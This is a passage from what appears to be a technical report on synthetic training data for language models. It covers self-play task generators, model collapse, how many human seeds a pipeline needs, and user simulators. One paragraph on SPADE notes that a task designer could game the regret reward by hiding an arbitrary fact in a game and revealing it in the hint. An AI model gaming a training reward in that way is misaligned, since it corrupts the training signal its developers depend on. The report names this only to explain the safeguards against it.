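The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample. The penalty for similar wording missed much of this repetition because it split the most common type into 22 groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that a penalty that applies only within the current batch also lets the proposer return to old questions in later rounds.

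To fix both problems, Li and colleagues trained the solver to reject invalid questions and had a frozen copy of the starting model compare each new question with eight others, rejecting it if any were of the same type. A new question passes about 43% of the time (0.9⁸) if 10% of the other questions are of its type, and about 6% of the time if 30% are. With these changes, the model kept its gains for ten rounds and finished 5.75 points above its starting score. But the method relied on a much stronger outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose labels taught the solver to spot invalid questions.

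### SPICE: documents that only the proposer can read

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why self-play fails without outside information. First, errors accumulate because the model trains on unverified questions and answers. As evidence, they report that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% to 63%. Second, a proposer that knows no more than the solver cannot really challenge it, so its questions become simpler and more repetitive.

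SPICE uses 20,000 documents to address both. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text, while the solver sees only the question. From a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, an early proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. A later one described an alien moon that exactly covers a Sun-sized star and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to compare ratios to reach the answer, which was the Earth–Sun distance given in the passage.

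Qwen3-4B-Base scored 35.8% before training. In the ablation, self-play without the corpus raised this by 4.9 points to 40.7%, and including the corpus added another 3.2 points, for 43.9%. Some of the 4.9 points may come from learning how to present an answer, since the untrained model scored 72.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in this evaluation but 88.6% in Li and colleagues'.

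The evidence that errors accumulate is strong, especially with the later findings on invalid questions, but the evidence that the proposer needs more knowledge than the solver is mixed. Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed proposer with 32 billion parameters, which presumably had more knowledge than the solvers. The four-billion-parameter solver scored 43.0% with it, compared with 39.5% with R-Zero and 40.7% with Absolute Zero. The eight-billion-parameter solver did slightly worse with it than with either method. However, a fixed proposer can't adjust to the solver, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

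The choice of documents strongly affected what the model learned, so whoever picks them still determines much of the curriculum. With mathematics documents alone, the model scored 53.4% on mathematics tests and 29.8% on general reasoning. With general documents, it scored 44.4% and 37.0%.

The proposer's reward mattered about as much as the documents. Liu and colleagues compared four rewards within SPICE, with everything else the same.

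| Proposer's reward | Highest for | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Tasks the solver rarely solves | 40.7 |
| Threshold | Any task that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | Tasks on which half the answers agree | 43.6 |
| SPICE | Tasks the solver solves half the time | 44.9 |

The SPICE reward is exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v is the variance of the results, p(1 − p), and p is the pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.67 at 20%, and 0.04 at 0% or 100%. A developer who already has a self-play loop can change this formula with very little effort.

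### SPADE: a model designs its own games

SPICE generates single questions, but in *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) a model writes whole environments as Python programs, including the rules, the reward and the checking code, and then learns to act in them. Human documents replace the seeds, with 15,000 mathematics and science texts used for games and 15,000 pieces of programming material for tool-use tasks. When it designs a new environment, the model also receives its own earlier ones that proved useful for training.

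The model writes a hint for each environment, and the solver plays the environment with and without it. Liu and colleagues call the difference in average score the regret. In one audio task, the average was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. When the solver never passes without the hint, a success with it shows that the task is possible.

A designer could exploit this measure by hiding an arbitrary fact in the game and revealing it in the hint. The instructions forbid hints that give the exact answer. Regret also makes up only 40% of the reward. The other 60% is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time without help.

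Training with SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests outside the generated games from 50.2% to 58.3%. Training it instead on 400 hand-engineered environments raised the average to 53.0%. About four-fifths of SPADE's gain came from four sets of program-generated puzzles, which resemble the training games more closely than the other tests do. On the other four tests, which cover competition mathematics, science questions and coding, the average gain was 2.9 points.

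Without the documents, the average reached only 53.5%. The Vendi score divided by the number of environments, which would be 1 if all were different, fell from 0.68 to 0.04. At one stage, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

People had also given the designer a list of six skills to cover, such as spatial reasoning and optimization. With only two of them listed, the average reached 53.7%, so the list of six skills helped about as much as the 15,000 documents. Liu and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using these same eight tests, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

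For tool use, the same model gained 5.7 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL, 3.6 on τ²-bench and 13.9 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of multi-step tool use. The designer saw no tasks from these benchmarks, but its instructions described the same kind of task, with simulated tools, stored data and a check for each request, so the model was tested on new tasks in a familiar form.

### Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play: the solution comes first

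*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) begins with mathematical problems with known solution methods, such as controlling stock, planning routes or dividing a limited budget. A program picks the numbers, and a conventional solver finds the best possible result. A language model then turns the complete problem and a passage from a real document into a setting with a database and at least ten tools. The known solution methods and the passages together replace the human seed.

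In a stock-control task, the agent has to find out the demand for each product through the tools before it orders. Its reward is

(u − u₀) / (u* − u₀)

where u is the agent's result, u₀ the result of a simple default policy, and u* the best possible result. Values below 0 count as 0. If the default policy earns 200, the best plan 1,000 and the agent 600, the reward is 0.5. As with the planted spreadsheet errors, the pipeline has a reference before the task exists, and no model has to judge the outcome.

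The pipeline produced 3,300 environments at one to three cents each. In a separate experiment, a frozen copy of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters built environments that the same model could not handle. On the largest version, with 11 items over 11 periods, the model scored 0.085 before training and 0.946 after. The frozen copy had access to the hidden numbers and the solution, so it could create hard tasks without being better at them than the model being trained.

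Training mostly improved how the model acted, since it could already do the mathematics. Before training, it scored 0.962 on five types of problem when it could read the whole problem at once, but only 0.204 when it had to use the tools. It scored only 0.231 with the tools even when given all the numbers at the start. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods. Training on three types of problem raised the score with tools to 0.815, and the model also improved on eight types it had not trained on.

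Shen and colleagues tested the model on three outside benchmarks. Its average on ten parts of BFCL rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and its travel-planning score rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulated year of running online shops, its average closing balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844, ahead of the larger Qwen3.7-Max at 165,224. The shop result is impressive, but it comes from five runs for each model. The shop benchmark is also fairly similar to the generated tasks, which include stock control, and several of the same researchers built it.

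### General Agent: the model picks the subject

In Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), a model, GLM-5.1, generates tasks without starting from documents or solved problems. It picks a subject, such as a day spa, and writes a database, tools, a simple task, a solution and a verifier. It then makes the task harder in four stages, and GPT-5-mini attempts each version 20 times to check that the pass rate is in the target range. The subject matter comes from GLM-5.1's pretraining, but people supplied the task format and nine ways to increase difficulty, including budget limits, irrelevant tools and spelling mistakes.

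The result was 4,504 tasks in 1,040 subject areas. Many were too easy for a stronger model, and GLM-5.1 succeeded in 79% of attempts even at the hardest level. The generator produced a fixed set of tasks in advance, so it did not improve alongside the solver.

Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run raised a model's average reward on General Agent's own tasks from 30% to about 70%. The outside tests used a different model, which had only been pretrained before it was trained to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts. Its score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCL and from 0.6% to 12.1% on part of MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers. Much of this gain may simply come from a pretrained model learning how to call tools from a strong teacher. The fully trained version of the same model scores 73.5% and 45.5% on the same tests.

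One of the spa tasks shows what can go wrong when no real person made the request. A pregnant customer wants a massage with soft pressure. The database lists a prenatal massage with medium pressure and a couples massage with light pressure, and the task's correct answer is the couples massage. GLM-5.1 usually books the prenatal massage and fails. A receptionist might well do the same and ask the therapist to be gentle. The task is consistent and solvable, but training on it would teach a model to book a couples massage for a pregnant woman who is coming alone.

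### How much human data is left

The table applies the six human inputs to these six systems.

| Human input | What remains |
|---|---|
| Seed | Human documents in SPICE, SPADE and Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play; one trivial program in Absolute Zero; none in R-Zero and General Agent |
| Text the generator learned from | Present in all six |
| Real artefacts | Python in Absolute Zero and the three environment generators; document collections; mathematical solvers in Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play |
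| Standard of success | Python's output, a document, a computed optimum or model-written checks; in R-Zero, the solver's own majority answer |
| Selection | Human rules on validity, repetition and difficulty in all six |
| Outcomes in the world | None |

"Zero human data" is therefore true only in the sense that nobody wrote the training questions or labelled the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) makes this narrower claim about an agent that learns to search, and states that the agent relies on an external search environment. More generally, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a gradual reduction in what people have to keep supplying during training, but say this does not mean that human goals, data, tools or environments are absent.

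R-Zero comes closest to the stronger claim, because even its reference answers come from the model. It also lost all its gains over ten rounds and ended below where it started. General Agent uses almost as little outside material, but nobody has reported a long run in which its generator and solver train together, so it is unclear whether it would decline too.

### When seedless generation works

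The most important condition for generating tasks without human seeds is an exact checker for both the tasks and the answers. Python can check both for small programs, and a conventional solver can for stock control. A majority vote is not reliable for either, because the model solving the tasks can repeat the same wrong answer or give conflicting answers to a question that makes no sense.

Each attempt also has to take little time and compute. In SPADE's main run, the solver played each game 80 times, 64 without the hint and 16 with it. With up to 2,400 games, that comes to as many as 192,000 plays. This is practical when each play runs a short Python program, but not when it requires waiting for a real customer to reply.

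Finally, the generator must already be competent in the domain. Self-play helped less when the model was smaller or weaker at code. In SPADE, the two smaller models often did worse with their own hints than without them, although they still improved overall. Documents can supply some of the information a generator lacks, as they did in SPICE, but the model still has to interpret them well enough to write a sound task.

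Repairing spreadsheet formulas meets all three conditions. Excel recalculates the totals, an attempt takes little compute, and models can reproduce the common mistakes. A developer could generate broken workbooks almost without limit and use the logged sessions only to set the proportions and wording of the requests. Self-play doesn't suit market analysis, which has no exact checker. A company's private accounting system may have exact rules, but a generator that wasn't trained on them would need the manuals or real records first.

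## Measuring how much human data a pipeline needs

Systems that work without human seeds still take information from pretraining, documents or checkers. A developer who wants to spend less on human data therefore needs to know how much the results depend on that data. Information theory limits what a generator can contribute by itself, but a developer can only find out how many seeds a particular pipeline needs by experiment.

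### What a generator cannot add

The limit comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for some facts about the world, G for the generator, and D for the data it writes. If D depends on W only through G, then

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; G)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Random sampling doesn't get around the limit, because the random numbers have nothing to do with W.

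Suppose a company's sales totals either include refunds or leave them out, and an outsider would consider both equally likely. Learning which is true gives one bit of information. If the generator's belief has an 80% chance of being right, that belief carries about 0.28 bits (1 minus the 0.72 bits of uncertainty that remain). A million practice workbooks based on that belief would together still hold at most 0.28 bits about what this company does, while one real report would settle the question.

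In most pipelines, D also depends on W through sources other than G. A logged request, a web page, Excel's recalculation and an accountant's verdict all add information the generator lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out gains from synthetic data, but it means new facts about users have to come from these outside sources.

### Computation can make information usable

Training on generated data can help even with no outside source, because the inequality doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position, so by the standard measures AlphaZero's millions of games added almost no information. But no player has the computing power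 to work out the best move from the rules alone, and the games made some of the information in the rules usable.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They look for the model that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the information in the model, and the remainder is noise to that learner. A file of randomly generated passwords is nearly all noise, while the code of a working algorithm contains a lot of structure.

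A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is one million bits. On random passwords, the loss hardly falls, so the area is close to zero.

This helps explain why a model can improve by repairing thousands of invented spreadsheets, even though every correct total follows from rules already in Excel. But epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. For example, a model could learn a lot from office requests that no office worker would send. No amount of computation could recover the company's refund rule either, because the rule doesn't follow from anything the generator knows.

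### A verifier adds information by selection

A verifier can supply a missing fact without writing any data. If the generator produces workbooks under both refund rules and an accountant accepts only those that match the company's practice, the accepted workbooks will all follow the right rule. Each accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, which is enough here to choose between the two rules.

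*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes an experiment on arithmetic problems. A model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as many training examples. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook its generator with a verifier that scored only about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

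The verifier's accuracy limits these gains. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining in linear regression, where a model predicts y from x with a set of coefficients. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a generated point if y is close enough to the value this estimate predicts. Filtering reduces random error at first, but over many rounds the model's coefficients converge to the verifier's. Making the verifier stricter changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. Early gains can therefore turn into losses if the verifier is biased.

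They also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a verifier, but with one they ended up looking about as clear as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images.

In a task pipeline, repeated filtering trains the model to reproduce the verifier's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. If a judging model accepts spreadsheets with typed-in totals instead of formulas, more rounds will produce a model that types in totals. Human effort may then help more if it goes into correcting the verifier than into writing new seeds.

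### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output that replaces real data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late one, in which the output hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that every sample is finite, so a rare case may be missing from one round's sample, and then no later model can learn it.

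A normal distribution shows the effect in its simplest form. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. Then discard the old distribution, draw 100 samples from the new one, and repeat. The fitted variance is

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of samples and x̄ is their average. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the expected value of s² is only (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

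Most runs keep less variance than the average, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. After 100 rounds, the median variance is only about 13% of the original.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) use this version in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* and prove that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. This happens because gains and losses multiply, so a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, the median variance is about 36% of its starting value.

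Collapse takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to n, the number of samples, so it would be very slow with millions of samples. Rare items are at much greater risk. By Suresh and colleagues' formula for discrete data, a kind of request that appears once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of replacement. The chance rises to about 82% for a kind that appears ten times, and one that appears 50 times is almost certain to survive.

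Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125M. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and had it write a continuation for every passage. They then fine-tuned each later model only on the continuations written by the one before. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text badly, rose and then levelled off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the final level at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

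This is some evidence that a little real data helps a lot, but the runs that kept real data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data. The models also generated their continuations with beam search, which searches for the most probable text and so removes variety by itself.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The theory in Shumailov and colleagues' article covers only full replacement, where all the training data come from the newest model. Their general formula mixes three sources: a share α from the newest model, β from the previous round's data, and γ from the original data. The article first stated that the theory sets α and γ to zero. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed this to β and γ. The correction doesn't alter the results, but it makes clear that they don't apply to a developer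 who keeps the original data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. Error does build up when each round fully replaces the data with, for example, 100 samples from a normal distribution fitted to the previous round's data. If the variance is estimated with the n − 1 formula, each round adds an uncorrelated error to the fitted mean, with an expected variance of 1/100 of the original variance. After 100 rounds, the root-mean-square error of the mean is one standard deviation of the original data.

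Now suppose each round adds 100 new samples to a growing pool and fits the distribution to the whole pool. The new samples make up only 1/i of the pool in round i, so the variance they add is about 1/(100i²). The total stays below 0.0165 however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, the error is about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for a single fit to the real data, even though only 1% of the pool is real.

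Accumulating data requires a training set 100 times as large, and it doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood avoids collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also gives artificial examples that violate those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though the data accumulates.

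*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model gets its information from stable sources. This setup resembles a common pipeline in which a fixed teacher model generates data for a student and never trains on the student's output.

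Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any rise in error to error that grows without limit. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence against it. Schaeffer and colleagues consider fully replacing human data with generated data unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

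That loss is also the main danger for a task pipeline. The developer should keep the original seeds, generate each new batch from them instead of from the previous batch, and track rare kinds of request separately.

### Experiments that vary the human share

Most experiments measure the human share of a training set by who wrote the words. This can understate how much a pipeline depends on people. A training set made entirely of web pages rewritten by a model has a human share of zero by this measure, even though people supplied most of its content.

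In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, keeping the amount of training data constant. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved models otherwise trained only on synthetic data. Matching the gain from 200 human examples took roughly ten times as many synthetic ones.

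These results come from older generators and narrow tasks, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the 90% figure, which may not carry over to current pipelines. The test questions came from the same human-made datasets, so the first few human examples may have taught the model each dataset's conventions, which a generator cannot infer.

Later studies looked at pretraining on a much larger scale. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model rewrote ordinary web pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. The researchers mixed the rewrites with the original web text so that synthetic data made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the total.

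Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text. But with larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A finer search put the best share of rewritten text at roughly 30%, but it tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) favoured a much larger synthetic share in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the study behind the "Synthetic Data Playbook". They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. A small model rewrote educational web pages in four formats, and the training data contained either the rewritten text alone or equal parts rewritten and original text.

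| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original pages alone scored 11.82, so even the weakest format improved on its source. Adding original text clearly helped in three formats, but for mathematics problems the difference was 0.11, which is smaller than the variation Niklaus and colleagues found between repeated runs. When they varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, scores were highest with a share between 60% and 80%.

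### Why the best share differs

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, offer a way to reconcile these figures. They trained models on different mixtures of educational web pages and the rewritten versions that Niklaus and colleagues had released, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss. Unlike Kang and colleagues, they included the cost of rewriting in the computing budget:

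C = 6ND + 4MRD

N is the number of parameters in the model being trained, M the number in the rewriting model, D the number of training tokens, and R the share of those tokens that are rewritten. If the two models are the same size, a rewritten token takes 10 units of compute for every 6 that an original token takes. Rewriting takes relatively more compute when the model being trained is small compared with the rewriter, which helps explain why the best rewritten share rose from under 10% at the smallest compute budget to 32% at a budget about 3,300 times as large.

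The best share also depended heavily on the test.

| Study | Test | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Predicting varied human text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Predicting varied human text | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Answering questions | Levels off at 77% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Mostly question benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Mathematics and code | 100% |

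The two studies that measured how well models predict human text agree closely, and so do the two that used questions. The studies also differ in their source text and formats, but the test probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 80%. Training on pages rewritten as questions and answers prepares a model for question benchmarks but makes it somewhat worse at handling ordinary prose. A developer therefore needs to check that the test behind a recommended share resembles the intended use before adopting it.

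The figure of 100% for mathematics and code leaves out the human data used at an earlier stage. The rewriting model had trained on human-supplied collections of mathematics and code that were better than anything in the web pages, so its rewrites passed on some of that knowledge.

Roberts and colleagues removed most of this advantage in a second experiment. They limited the human text to five billion tokens and trained a rewriter with the same number of parameters as the final model on that text, plus only 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. Mixtures with rewrites still beat the best result from human text alone at every size up to three billion parameters. This is strong evidence for the argument about computation, since the rewriter had very little information beyond what was in the five billion tokens.

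### Rewriting documents and writing from scratch

A rewriting model is given a whole page of facts, while a model that writes from scratch is given only a topic and fills in the rest from its training. Kang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same generator and the same web collection. The generator wrote textbook chapters from keywords and outlines for the from-scratch method.

Training only on textbooks gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, while training only on rewritten pages nearly matched web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks began to outperform pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% remained worse. For smaller models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse in the results for textbooks but not for rewritten text, although both involved only one round of generation.

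The likely problem is that a few keywords carry much less human information than a page does. The textbook style is probably not to blame, because Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriting pages as tutorials, which have a similar style, helped. The two studies used different tests, so this comparison is indirect.

Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM* lies between the two methods. It extracts concepts from web documents, combines those from several documents, and has a model write questions and answers about them. In mathematics, the gains levelled off at about 300 billion synthetic tokens. Larger models needed less data. An eight-billion-parameter model came close to its best performance at one trillion tokens, and a three-billion-parameter model did so at four trillion. The plateau shows that recombination has diminishing returns, but it is unclear whether using more documents would have raised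 it.

A larger generator doesn't make up for missing source material. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters produced better rewrites than one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 1 billion. When they compared two small generators, variety mattered more than following the format. Qwen3 followed the format every time, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same text. SmolLM2 rarely repeated an opening, and its data trained the better model even though it produced a complete solution only 68% of the time.

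### The number and quality of seeds

Niklaus and colleagues also tested how the quality of the source pages affects the score. When both the rewritten and the original halves of the data came from low-quality pages, the average score was 9.63, compared with 14.30 when both came from high-quality pages. Mixing rewritten low-quality pages with high-quality originals gave 12.99, which is better than the 11.82 from unrewritten high-quality pages alone. Low-quality pages can therefore be useful as long as the rewrites are mixed with good human text.

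The second experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much useful training data a fixed stock of seed documents can yield. For their largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at a budget eight times as large. By their formula, that is an increase from about 0.4 rewritten tokens per original token in the stock to nearly 12. With human text alone, performance got worse once the budget exceeded about three passes over the stock. A developer with plenty of computing power and few documents should therefore generate more rewritten text from each document. The benefit also depends on the stock, since rewriting helped less with a different web collection.

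These experiments don't establish how many seeds a task pipeline needs. Roberts and colleagues varied how much they expanded a fixed stock of five billion tokens, while Ashok and May varied the number of human examples without changing the expansion of each one. SPICE's comparison with and without its documents and the slow growth of templates in *FineInstructions* don't determine the best balance between the two either. Pretraining on web pages also differs from training an agent on office tasks. A developer therefore has to measure the balance directly.

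### A procedure for finding the number of seeds

The experiment keeps the size of the training set constant and changes how many seeds it comes from.

1. Set aside the test first. Collect real requests that arrived after the seeds, from users who contributed no seeds, and keep them in their natural proportions. People should check the reference answers.
2. Choose a training-set size and several numbers of seeds. Draw the seeds at random from the same pool, and draw each set more than once, because 100 seeds can be unusually good or bad by chance.
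3. Expand each set to the same total size with the same generator and checks. Fewer seeds then means more variants of each.
4. Train the same starting model on each set for the same number of steps, and test it on the fresh requests.
5. Repeat with a training set twice as large, so that each seed has twice as many variants.
6. Compare what one more percentage point costs through new seeds and through further expansion.

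The following numbers are invented. A developer tests the spreadsheet assistant on 2,000 fresh requests. Each seed costs $20 to collect, clean and check, and each generated task costs $0.50, including training.

| Seeds | Variants per seed (12,000 tasks) | Success with 12,000 tasks | Success with 24,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 40% | 41% |
| 300 | 40 | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 53% | 56% |
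| 3,000 | 4 | 55% | 59% |

Going from 100 to 300 seeds costs $4,000 and adds seven points, at about $570 per point. Doubling the number of tasks costs $6,000 regardless of the number of seeds. The next table shows the cost of each additional point.

| Current seeds | Cost per point from the next step in seeds | Cost per point from doubling the variants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $570 | $6,000 |
| 300 | $2,330 | $3,000 |
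| 1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

With 100 seeds, the developer should clearly buy more. With 1,000, expansion gives the same gain as buying more seeds at a tenth of the cost. Expansion becomes the better choice somewhere between 300 and 1,000 seeds, and a run with 600 would narrow that range.

The comparison at 300 seeds is inconclusive. If two models get different results on 10% of the 2,000 requests, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. When the measured gain is two points, the true gain could easily be one or three, so each point gained through expansion could cost anywhere from $2,000 to $6,000. Repeated training runs would add further variation. The developer would need more test requests to resolve the comparison, and these also require human effort.

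The answer depends on prices as well as scores. If each generated task cost $5, as it might with long attempts in reinforcement learning, expansion from 1,000 seeds would cost $20,000 a point, the same as new seeds. A better generator could favor either expansion or new seeds, so the developer should repeat at least part of the experiment after changing generators.

An average score can also hide the loss of rare cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going from 1,000 to 3,000 seeds adds two points overall but 15 points on kinds of request that each make up less than 1% of the log. The extra $40,000 may be worth paying if those requests include payroll corrections, even if the overall gain alone doesn't seem to justify it. To measure the gain on rare requests, the developer needs a separate test with enough of them, because a random sample of 2,000 would contain only a few of each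 kind.

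## Simulating users in a conversation

An agent that serves customers has to talk to them to find out what they want, while one that repairs a formula can work alone. In the shop example, Ms Hartley might forget her order number, misread a question or give up halfway. An agent that practises only on complete written instructions never encounters these problems.

Developers use a user simulator, a model that plays the part of a human user in training or testing, because real customers are too slow for reinforcement learning. Agent World Model's training used 1,024 attempts per step. If each attempt were a five-minute conversation with a person, a single step would take about 85 hours of human time. Logged conversations can't replace live users either, because they contain no replies to questions the old agent didn't ask.

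Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, define the simulator's job as reproducing

P(uₜ | u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; C)

A user simulator models the probability of each possible next user message uₜ, given the earlier messages from the user (u) and the agent (a), and the user's goals and preferences (C). The simplest simulator is a general-purpose model with a prompt that describes the user's goal and asks for short messages and limited patience. A developer can also show the model similar human conversations, fine-tune it to predict what logged users wrote next, or use reinforcement learning to reward realistic replies.

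Models can improve by practicing with simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system called UserRL, in which such practice helped a mid-sized open model outperform proprietary ones, a result confirmed in tests with people.

In the earlier pipelines, people supplied requests, files and standards for a generator to vary. Simulating users needs human data for a different purpose, because only records of real people can show whether the simulation is right. An invented payroll sheet is a fair exercise even if no company has one like it, because Excel still calculates it correctly. A simulated customer is part of the environment, and no program can calculate what a real customer would say next. If simulated customers always give their order number at once, the agent learns to serve customers who do that.

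### Ten thousand synthetic replies and ten thousand real ones

Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to train a simulator on generated replies in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* They are on the Stanford team that built HumanLM, a simulator that predicts how particular people will respond to posts, news stories and chatbots.

One example is a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining your life. A model with a plain prompt gave a balanced answer. With better instructions it took a side, but it gave much the same reasons every time. Real commenters mocked the post, wrote about their feelings, or analysed why Reddit was becoming political. One disagreed, saying that many people aren't in a position to ignore politics.

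Wu and Khatua then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm (standard GRPO), pipeline and computing power. The reward was BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar a generated reply is to a reference reply. It rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data, so a developer who saw only the synthetic results would have thought the method worked.

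To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each reply was to Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset, by averaging the log-probabilities it assigned to the reply's tokens. Replies from GPT-4o-mini fell in the same high-probability range as Qwen's own, although different companies built the two models. Real replies spread over a much wider and less probable range. They think language models are converging on similar representations, and that training on synthetic replies therefore keeps a model within the range it already covers.

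The experiment is good evidence that generated replies are easier to imitate than real ones. It is weaker evidence about what a model learns from generated replies, because each curve measures similarity only to the kind of reply the model was trained on. A direct test would measure how well a model trained on generated replies predicts real ones.

The reward also depends on how closely each attempt matches a single reply, as measured by BERTScore, but someone who dislikes a plan might write "bad idea" one day and something sarcastic the next. If the reward stays flat, the model may have learned nothing, or it may have learned something about people that BERTScore doesn't capture. The log-probabilities have a similar problem because odd spelling and unusual opinions both lower them.

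Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case. They also suggest, without having tested it, that a small amount of real data might seed better-targeted synthetic data. This seems plausible, given how much the first few human examples helped in Ashok and May's experiments.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only real replies to build its user simulator, collecting 216,000 of them from 26,000 people. It also changed the reward so that the simulator learns to describe the user's state of mind in six respects, such as stance, emotion and goal. A judging model scores whether each description fits the real reply, and also scores the replies the simulator writes.

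On average, HumanLM's replies scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with real people's replies, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model. Fine-tuning on the exact wording of real replies lowered the score to 6.5, because the model learned people's tone, but its replies often took the opposite side. On conversations with chatbots, HumanLM scored 6.1, compared with 5.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

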